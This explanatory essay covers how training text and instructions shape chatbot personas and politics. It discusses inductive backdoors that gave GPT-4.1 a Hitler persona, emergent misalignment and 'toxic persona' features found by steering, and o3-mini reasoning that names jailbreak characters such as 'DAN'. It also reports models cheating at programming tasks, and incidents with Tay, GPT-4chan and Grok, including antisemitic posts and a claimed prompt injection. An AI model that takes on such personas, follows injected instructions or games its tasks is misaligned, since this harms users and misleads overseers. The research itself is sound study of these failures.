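Training text can shift a model's politics even when it contains no political opinions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name used only in the nineteenth century. The resulting model, mentioned earlier for counting 38 American states, also described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, a model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

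Another training set contained 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner). Each fact was harmless and did not identify Hitler by itself. After fine-tuning on these facts, the model behaved as Hitler and became broadly hostile to human interests.

Betley and colleagues suggest an explanation in terms of probability:

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(examples | persona) × P(persona)

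The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A modern assistant would almost never give 208 archaic bird names in a row, so the first factor rules out that persona. The examples fit equally well with a persona that speaks from the nineteenth century about everything and one that is modern except about birds. The second factor favours the nineteenth-century persona, because GPT-4.1's original training text has many nineteenth-century speakers and presumably nobody who is old-fashioned only about birds. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact and don't claim it can predict the effect of a new set of examples.

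The Hitler persona helps separate trolling from repetition. A forum member who suddenly adopted it would almost certainly be trolling, but none of the 90 training answers was provocative, so the model can't have learned provocation from them. Nor is it repeating its fine-tuning text, which expresses no political views. The persona's views must come from what GPT-4.1 had already learned about Hitler, much of it presumably written by historians, novelists and screenwriters. Those views may agree with Hitler's own writings on many points, but even an accurate portrait by other people differs from a record of what he said.

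### When the party is the state

A ruling party that controls the press can put far more text online than any think tank. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied China in most detail. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long stretches of wording from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models.

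About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher among pages that mention political leaders and institutions, reaching 24% for one topic. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most came from other websites that had copied the official wording. Commercial models had also been trained on this wording. When given the first ten words of a 20-word phrase typical of these articles, they completed it almost exactly 3% to 10% of the time.

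Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 additional documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first version answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less strongly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

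Nobody outside the companies can repeat this with commercial chatbots, so Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt was in. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

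People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the state does, and this could also explain the difference between languages. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable chatbots tended to be to its government in the national language, relative to English. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the comparison with newer models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. National pride alone would not obviously produce that pattern, although the comparison can't prove that state media caused it.

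Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state outlets' own websites in another large training collection. Among English pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from outlets under state control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state-owned and state-funded media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Most of the change came from a decline in the share of pages from independent public broadcasters, many of which had blocked the programs that collect web pages.

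State media make up a larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. Their share is 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is lower than Waight and colleagues' 1.64% because Li and colleagues didn't count copies on other websites.

Some developers choose such text on purpose. *MediaGPT* (2023) describes a model for Chinese media organisations, trained on about 250 gigabytes of text from influential Chinese outlets and officially backed English ones. Its makers praise these sources for their quality and credibility.

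Chatbots can also find state media when they search the web. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) did not find that chatbots generally cite state-controlled outlets more than the outlets' share of readers would suggest. But compared with English prompts, Mandarin prompts produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state-controlled outlets, and Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian ones.

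Scripted news fits neither trolling nor held belief very well. The officials who write it want readers to accept it, so it isn't trolling. But an editor who prints it under orders may not believe it, and censors remove replies from people who disagree. When a chatbot answering in Chinese calls China a democracy, its answer may accurately reflect what people in China can publish without showing what they believe.

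A government can also influence chatbots through the companies that make them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes restrictions that Chinese law imposes on developers from bias that a model picks up from its training text. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o to 99% of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Favourability in both languages is hard to attribute to Chinese-language text alone, and suggests that the developer's choices or legal duties played a part.

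### Believers or caricatures

Two of the tests described earlier help to show what kind of partisan these models are imitating. They check whether answers change with the audience and whether answers are coherent across topics. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing ones. Many are leading questions, so each set resembles a conversation with a sympathiser. A firm believer should go along with one set and resist the other. The scores below run from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

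| Training answers | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Human resources advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Preference for country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The model trained on human resources advice behaved most like a believer. It resisted the right-wing prompts slightly better than the original GPT-4.1 and was more receptive to the left-wing ones. The model trained on right-leaning economics, by contrast, was about equally extreme with both sides, and no more extreme on the right-wing prompts than the model trained on balanced answers. A dry academic tone may have made both models more likely to discuss any thesis. Some prompts also ask for a persuasive essay, and writing one isn't a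 sign of conviction.

The model trained on false food-safety advice mostly agreed with whoever was asking, which makes it closer to Munro's flatterer than to a believer or a troll. Another model, trained on 50 sales messages for dietary supplements, showed a much weaker tendency to agree with the user, scoring 0.28 on the right-wing prompts and 0.33 on the left-wing ones. But when a user suggested the world would be better without landlords, it took the user's side and ended by inviting them to a housing reading group, much as its training messages ended by offering to send a product.

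The best evidence of coherence comes from a German questionnaire that matches people to political parties by their views on 38 policies. The original GPT-4.1's answers matched the Greens most closely. After training on right-leaning economics answers rewritten in an ordinary chatbot tone, its answers matched the FDP, a party that favours free markets and personal freedom, most closely, with 77% agreement. Agreement with the far-right AfD was 50%. The Political Compass also placed the trained model on the right economically and on the liberal side socially. Many free-market economists hold this combination of views, so the model seems to have taken on the views of a recognisable type of author rather than those of a general right-winger.

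The model trained to prefer country music is harder to match with real people. It was trained on 100 short answers about songs, yet it agreed with the AfD 89% of the time and scored in the authoritarian right of the Political Compass. The answers contained some hints about values, such as praise for lyrics "that aren't filthy". But plenty of country fans have moderate or left-wing politics, and GPT-4.1's training text must include many of them. By Betley and colleagues' reasoning, the model should have assigned at least as much probability to a moderate country fan as to a far-right one.

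Graham and colleagues checked whether the link between music and politics was only their own assumption. They had models from six companies label the music answers and a set of other preferences as left or right, and the labels matched the researchers' own 92% of the time. This shows that language models widely share the association, but it could still be a stereotype.

Some of the connections are purely verbal and don't reflect the views of real people with those politics. When asked to choose between physical directions, models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" more often than the original model, and those trained on left-leaning economics chose them less often. But a model trained on a snobbish love of classical music moved right on some subjects and left on others, including the environment. Graham and colleagues take such cases as a sign that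 the models adopt specific personas and don't simply become right-wing.

Survey data offer a more direct comparison with real partisans. Graham and colleagues gave the models 1,506 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked American adults. They then scored how closely each model's distribution of answers matched those of Democrats and Republicans, with 1 meaning an identical distribution.

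| Training answers | Match with Democrats | Match with Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.709 | 0.662 |
| Balanced economics | 0.724 | 0.690 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 |
| Preference for country music | 0.619 | 0.677 |
| Preference for pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.696 | 0.620 |

Training on right-leaning economics brought the model closer to real Republicans without taking it further from Democrats. Training on the country-music answers took it much further from Democrats but only slightly closer to Republicans, as one would expect from a caricature. Both left-leaning sets made the model a little less like real Democrats, whom GPT-4.1 already resembled more than it did Republicans. A model's match with a party also falls when it gives the same answer every time to a question that divides the party's supporters, so a lower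 score could mean that the model's position is wrong or that it holds the right position too uniformly.

Researchers could distinguish them by looking at how opinions go together in individual people. Surveys record each person's answers to many questions, so they show what share of those who want lower taxes also want longer prison sentences. If that share is 60%, a fine-tuned model that supports lower taxes should support longer sentences in about 60 of 100 new conversations. If it does so in 95, it has learned a real connection and exaggerated it.

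## Chatbots that provoked, and what mockery looks like inside a model

Most of the offensive answers described so far came from experiments in which researchers chose the training text and wrote the questions. Tay, GPT-4chan and Grok offended people on public websites, where strangers wrote many of the prompts, some hoping for a shocking reply. This raises the question of who was trolling, which hardly comes up when a researcher tests a model alone.

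### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that used the slang of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians. Tay also learned from the people who wrote to it. A few hours after the release, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Within 16 hours Tay had sent more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended it.

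The people who answered the call from 4chan were trolling. Some may also have believed what they wrote, but they sent it to Tay to cause a scene. They used a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. A tweet produced this way is evidence about the user who dictated it, but shows almost nothing about Tay.

Other tweets are harder to classify. Because Tay learned from its conversations, it also gave offensive replies to harmless questions. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The user wasn't trolling, and it's unlikely that anyone held that belief. The reply was probably a meaningless combination of phrases that trolls had sent Tay.

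Microsoft apologised for the tweets. TNW's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) credits the company with accepting responsibility instead of simply blaming users, although Microsoft also described a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability", without explaining what the vulnerability was. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, blamed the design, since a bot that learns to talk on a platform full of abuse will learn some abuse. The attack and the design both mattered, because the users wanted to provoke and Microsoft had built a chatbot that would learn from them. The chatbot's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion and left the conversation if a user kept pressing.

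### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. *Automated Trolling*, an essay on the case, reports that the dataset contained more than 134 million posts. Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on the same board. According to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), they made over 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. The board's users were confused at first, but soon concluded from the frequency of the posts that a bot was writing them.

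Kilcher called the exercise a "prank and light-hearted trolling", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. His target is less obvious. He said that the board's users expect bots and foul language, and that they mostly wondered why somebody in the Seychelles was posting in every thread. AI researchers took more offence, and 360 people signed a statement condemning the project. Kurenkov read the messages on Kilcher's public Discord server and found that Kilcher had partly expected this reaction. Kilcher had also planned at first to write a paper on whether the bots could pass for people. Kurenkov concludes that Kilcher either wanted to provoke or knew that he would, but that he was also curious.

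Kilcher thought GPT-4chan had captured the board's mix of "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust", so by his own description trolling was part of what it learned. But many of the board's users express racist and antisemitic views, and some of them surely mean it. GPT-4chan is therefore a real counterpart to the invented model B, which learned mostly from provocateurs, except that nobody knows what share of the board's posts were sincere. Finding out would mean labelling a sample of them as sincere or not, which would be hard because they are anonymous. Members of Hardaker's horse group could look up a poster's history and still often disagreed about whether the poster was sincere.

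The diary test that separated models A and B might also fail here. A model fine-tuned only on forum posts will tend to write a forum post even under a diary heading. Its diary entries could be as provocative as its other output, and we would learn little from them about the board's users.

Kilcher pointed out that GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov explains this without assuming that a model can learn from trolls and still keep track of the truth. On the multiple-choice part, all these models did worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions, so a model that forgets some of what it learned will move up towards chance. On the part with written answers, a reply counts as truthful if it says nothing false, even if it is irrelevant, so a model that rambles can do well.

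### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public when users of the social network X tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the preceding exchanges. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". Grok answered with a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem, it named Hitler.

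Whoever ran the Steinberg account was almost certainly trolling, using a false identity and a subject chosen to enrage. The users who followed up with leading questions probably included trolls, sympathisers and curious people. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That can't be the full explanation, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references came without such prompting.

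xAI published a fuller explanation a few days later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had mistakenly brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. The company's staff ran experiments to find out which lines had done the damage, and named three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to work out the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its usual values and to reinforce whatever leanings the user had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the thread.

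Munro compares the troll with the flatterer, and Grok's instructions had elements of both. An instruction to match the tone of a post makes a chatbot a flatterer, since an antisemitic reply will please an antisemite who asked for one. An instruction not to fear offending the politically correct comes closer to trolling, because it singles out a group whose anger doesn't matter. Grok could follow both at once because it was answering one user in front of everybody else. The trolls on Oprah Winfrey's message board had also played to two audiences. Of the personas discussed so far, this one probably comes closest to a troll. xAI presumably wrote the instructions to make Grok livelier and didn't want Nazi posts, so the company wasn't trolling in the strict sense, though it had at some point asked for a character that wouldn't mind giving offence.

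Outsiders had other explanations. Czopek's article, which appeared before xAI's statement, mentions a different change of instructions. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had altered Grok's public system prompt, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Alex Mahadevan works at the Poynter Institute, the journalism organisation that owns PolitiFact, where Czopek writes. He added that xAI had partly trained Grok on posts from X, where conspiracy theories are common. In June, Musk had asked users for statements that were politically incorrect but true, to use in training. Many of the replies were false, including claims that second-hand smoke doesn't exist.

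The timing doesn't show which change caused the posts, since they appeared less than a day after the faulty update and only a few days after the public change. xAI gave no figures from its experiments in its statement, so nobody outside the company could judge how much each line had contributed.

Even if xAI was right about the three lines, they don't explain what Grok wrote, because none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. The thread supplied some of the hostility, but Grok must have learned the surname meme and its usual targets from its training text. In the opening section's formula, the instructions changed which persona was likely to answer, and the training text determined what it would say.

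xAI had already given the same kind of explanation twice in 2025. In February, Grok had been ignoring sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an instruction that an employee had added. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. These episodes make it more plausible that a few words can transform Grok's answers.

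By about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, roughly when the 16 hours ended, Grok was posting that it condemned Nazism "unequivocally". It later described itself as "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is another reply produced under whatever instructions are then in force, so neither statement is a confession. But the speed of the reversal is evidence against Grok having a stable stance, as its praise for Hitler depended on a prompt that lasted less than a day.

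### Incidents in 2026

In March 2026, users of X began asking Grok for "vulgar" posts and telling it not to hold back. Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* describes racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism, and a post falsely blaming Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died. When an account with the branding of the Glasgow club Celtic asked for a post about Celtic's rival Rangers, Grok blamed Rangers for a fatal disaster at their stadium in 1971. Manchester United, a rival of Liverpool, complained about posts on the air crash that killed eight of its players.

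These users wanted to upset rival fans, and they ran the audience test by accident. Grok abused whichever club or religion it was asked to abuse, including both sides of the same rivalry, so the posts can't reflect any settled view. In a post that MyJoyOnline quotes, Grok said it had written them "strictly because users prompted me". This explanation is weak evidence by itself, but the pattern of requests supports it.

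The Hillsborough post also shows how trolling can draw on belief, since Grok turned a claim that many people had once believed into an insult. The police originally blamed Liverpool supporters, and that story stood for years until the families' campaigning discredited it.

In August, Grok posted false accusations against Musk and a call for an assassination. Grok attributed the posts to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of the operator's. xAI had no reason to want such posts about its owner, which again suggests that users provoked them.

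Tangermann and Christian (2026) described an incident that month that looked quite different in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they typed "I'm alone with an African" into Google, the AI-written summary above the search results advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice for people from India and several other countries. The model may have interpreted "I'm alone with" as a sign of fear, which would make the advice sensible, but then the other person's nationality shouldn't affect it. The Reddit user who first noticed the problem had found that the advice varied between groups.

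The search contained no insult, and the reply read like a safety leaflet, without jokes. The reply was bigoted but not provocative. If researchers could detect mockery inside a model, they should find it when a model writes the Hillsborough posts but not when one writes the safety advice.

### Finding a feature and turning it up or down

As a language model reads or writes a piece of text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. A single number in such a list rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list out of a large stock of fixed patterns, using only a few patterns at a time:

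activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and is itself a list of numbers. Each a is the strength of that feature at this point in the text, and most of the strengths are zero. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the texts in which it is strongest and look for what they have in common. If nearly all of the texts are sneering restaurant reviews, the researchers may label the feature "scathing review".

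A feature that is merely present when a model is sarcastic might have nothing to do with causing the sarcasm. To check, researchers alter the activations while the model is writing:

new activations = activations + α × d

A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. For example, if the pattern is (0, 2, −1) and α is 3, researchers add 0, 6 and −3 to the three corresponding numbers (real lists have thousands). If the model becomes sarcastic when the feature is turned up and stops when it is turned down, the feature helps to cause sarcasm. An α that is too large produces gibberish, so researchers usually limit how many answers may be incoherent.

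### Bad advice and sarcastic characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study the effect described earlier, in which a chatbot trained to write insecure code becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question got a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

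Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it give malicious answers on other subjects. When a version trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the features responsible among the 2.1 million in their autoencoder. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, picked out 1,000 features that had grown stronger, and turned up each one to find the ten that most strongly controlled malicious behaviour. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text when a morally dubious character is speaking. Turning it up made GPT-4o talk like a comic villain.

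Six of the other nine relate to mockery. Three represent sarcasm directly: one responds to satirical bad advice, one to sarcasm in reported speech, and one to sarcastic characters in fiction. The other three are more loosely related and respond to understatement, scathing reviews, and descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

Wang and colleagues explain that training a model on bad car-maintenance advice strengthens sarcasm because fine-tuning strengthens whichever personas make the training answers more probable. On the web, a person who advises readers never to see a doctor is quite likely to be joking. Betley and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the effect of the archaic bird names.

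The two kinds of wrong advice had different effects, which supports this. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a stronger "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more satirical or absurd answers. In models trained on subtly wrong advice, such answers were less common and the "understatement" feature tended to be active instead. GPT-4o apparently distinguished advice too bad to be serious from advice that might mislead someone.

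The features also had different effects. Turning up the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas the "sarcasm/satire" feature could produce factual errors. The patterns overlap but are distinct, which is fairly good evidence that a model can represent mockery separately from plain hostility, even though a reader often can't tell the two apart from a single answer.

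Wang and colleagues treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent and replaced them with newly generated ones, so their main malice score leaves out much of the open joking and may miss some of the mockery.

They also trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding wrong answers. The original model's reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training, the reasoning sometimes named another character, such as a "bad boy" or an "edgy persona". This is closer to an intention to provoke than a feature is, since the model describes a character who likes to shock and then answers as that character. But some other names, such as "DAN", come from characters that users made up to get around ChatGPT's rules, so the model may have been copying what it had read about misbehaving chatbots.

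The toxic persona was sometimes detectable before it affected any answers. It grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for malice. The change was also easily undone, since training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of malicious answers to 0.1%. Like Grok's sixteen-hour episode, this suggests that a persona can take over quickly without replacing the others the model has learned.

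### Tracing the features to web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked what sort of text such features come from. They used four openly available models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, so that comparing the two would cancel out changes due to the subject alone. In all four models, the harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get round a chatbot's rules. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity.

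Vetter and colleagues selected 126 features that looked relevant and turned them up one at a time in the well-behaved copies. Twenty-five of them made the models malicious. In Gemma 3, turning up a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant produced malicious answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features picked at random had almost no effect.

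Not all the powerful features were mocking. The strongest in Llama was labelled "propagandistic praise", and the strongest in Gemma 2 was "prescriptive gender morality", which led the model to lay down moral rules about the sexes. Those labels suggest a party newspaper and a preacher, which are usually earnest, so a model can apparently also give objectionable answers when it takes on an earnest character. The labels are rough, though, because a language model wrote many of them after seeing a few example texts. Another language model judged which answers were malicious, and it might have counted as malicious some old-fashioned moralising that a reader in 1913 would have found respectable.

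The companies don't publish their training texts, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web pages from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. They averaged the strength of each of 23 features over each page, then examined the pages with the highest averages. For some features, these were stories and role-play about villains, or accounts of domination and abuse. For the sarcasm features, the pages covered many topics but shared irony, mockery and cynical criticism. Across the features, most of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, or fan pages about fictional characters.

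This ranking identifies pages that resemble what a feature responds to, which may not be the pages the model learned the feature from. Vetter and colleagues partly tested this by fine-tuning each model on a feature's top thousand pages. The feature grew stronger in 21 of 23 cases. But the human-written pages didn't reliably make the models malicious, even after a program had converted them into questions and answers. The highest rate of malicious answers from any model was under 5%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent.

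Synthetic text worked better. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached about 10%, compared with 4% for questions and answers inspired by random pages. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a persona from the original training text to the role of assistant, rather than teaching a new one. If so, a chatbot whose training text includes a great deal of trolling could learn how trolls write without behaving like one, unless something else, such as fine-tuning, attached that persona to the assistant.

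### Looking for mockery in a political answer

Neither team tested political opinions in this way. Wang and colleagues included "What are your political beliefs?" among their 44 questions, but they scored the answers for malice and ignored which side the model took. Researchers could apply the same method to a model that opposes votes for women, though they would need to take some care.

Researchers would first have to check that their sarcasm feature distinguishes a comic column against the suffragettes from a sincere speech making the same argument. It might not, because Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that such features respond to political blogs, and people who write angry political blogs are often both sarcastic and sincere. If it doesn't, a high reading would only mean that the model's output was scornful.

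If the feature passed that check, researchers could turn it down and ask the question again. Suppose the model opposes votes for women in 66 of 100 conversations, like the hypothetical period model in the opening section. If it still does so in 62 with the sarcasm feature turned down, the mockery was mostly tone. If the number falls to 20, most of the opposition came from characters who were mocking somebody. Researchers would also need to turn down unrelated features to check whether any disturbance of the model has the same effect.

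A low reading for sarcasm wouldn't rule out trolling. The trolls in the horse group posed as worried new owners and gave no sign that they were joking. In a separate experiment on models that cheat at programming tasks, Wang and colleagues found a feature that is active when one character lies to another. A search for trolling should probably include a feature like that.

A high reading would not establish an intention to provoke either. In records of real conversations, the three main sarcasm features were most active when a user had told the chatbot to be sarcastic. From a high reading during the Hillsborough posts, we would therefore learn little more than that Grok had detected the request. An intention to provoke also involves expecting a reaction and choosing words to get it. Researchers could look for this by repeating the audience test while they measure the features. If the model's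 mocking and deceptive features became more active only for the reader most likely to be hurt, that would be much better evidence of trolling than sarcasm alone.

A period model would need its own autoencoder, because features found in GPT-4o can't be transferred directly to a model with different parameters. *A Modest Proposal* would make a good check on the result, alongside sincere pamphlets about the Irish poor. Talkie's parameters are public, so an outside group could then examine its answer about the Black professor, using segregationist pamphlets from before 1931 as the earnest comparison and racist joke books from the same period as the comic one.

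## Where the political lean of general chatbots comes from

Far more people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude than use period models or models trained on partisan tweets. The makers of these general chatbots say they aim for balance, and critics most often accuse the chatbots of leaning left. Such a lean could come from the ordinary web pages in the training text or from post-training. The companies publish neither, so the best evidence comes from smaller models whose makers publish both.

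### The politics of ordinary training text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose training texts don't overlap. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six collections and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

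| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
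| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

More than 93% of the documents in each collection were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. The true imbalance may be larger, because when Ceron and colleagues tested their sorting method on news articles that people had already labelled, it identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. They also counted pages from news outlets with a known political leaning and found more from left-leaning outlets than from right-leaning ones.

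Left-leaning documents focus more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones focus more on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Because their subjects often differ, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents doesn't mean that the web offers two left-wing answers to every question for each right-wing one. To compare the documents fairly with a model's answers, researchers would need to measure support for particular policies.

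### Comparing the text with the model

Ceron and colleagues chose eight policies, including an expanded welfare state, environmental protection and restrictive migration policy. A language model marked which documents supported or opposed each one. A collection's stance on a policy is then

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5.

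To measure the models' political lean, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, which match voters to parties by their opinions. One statement, that childcare should be free for at least three days a week, counts towards the welfare state. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, and combined these with 12 different instructions. They collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. The average answer ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to either end only when the model consistently takes the same side. A habit of agreeing with everything would partly cancel out, because the model would also agree with the reversed versions.

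The models' answers mostly supported welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They mostly opposed free-market economics, restrictive migration policy and tight public finances, and showed only a weak stance on law and order. The training text leaned the same way. Across seven pairings of a model with text it was trained on, the average correlation between the two sets of stances was r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was highest (0.96) for OLMo after training on example answers and lowest (0.66) for Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer. The Pythia result was not statistically significant.

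This is consistent with chatbots repeating the balance of opinion in their sources, but doesn't prove that they do. Each correlation rests on only eight policies, so the margin of error is wide. Falcon's estimate of 0.88 is compatible with anything from 0.46 to 0.98. The policies also aren't independent. People who want more welfare tend to want more environmental protection and looser migration rules too, so almost any left-leaning model will correlate with almost any left-leaning body of text. A match on seven policies is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. The four base-training collections also resemble one another so closely (their stances correlate at 0.96 on average) that Falcon would presumably match Pythia's training text about as well as its own.

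A base model's opinions must come from its training text, but not necessarily from the balance of openly political documents. They might come from the neutral 94%, which includes reference works and scientific papers, or from a tendency to approve of any proposal that sounds helpful. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on collections that differ only in political balance. The experiments with partisan posts and scripted Chinese news come close to this. The added text moved those models in the expected direction, so ordinary training text probably has a similar influence, though the experiments don't show how large that influence is.

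*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris during the 2024 election. Many put the favourable share at 60% to 80% or more, when polls showed an almost even split. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller and changed direction depending on the poll. Because the question was about other people's opinions, a chatbot could overestimate Harris's popularity without having a political leaning in its persona. Training text that praised her more than her poll numbers warranted would be enough to produce the error.

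### What post-training adds

OLMo is the only one of these three models whose post-training text has been published. About 2.5% of that text is political, compared with 5.4% of the base-training collections, but the political part is more one-sided. Among the sampled example answers, 3,289 leaned left and 523 leaned right. The answers' stance was significantly stronger than that of the base-training text on five of the eight policies. This could have been unintentional, since a developer checking 145,000 examples for quality could easily overlook a few thousand political ones.

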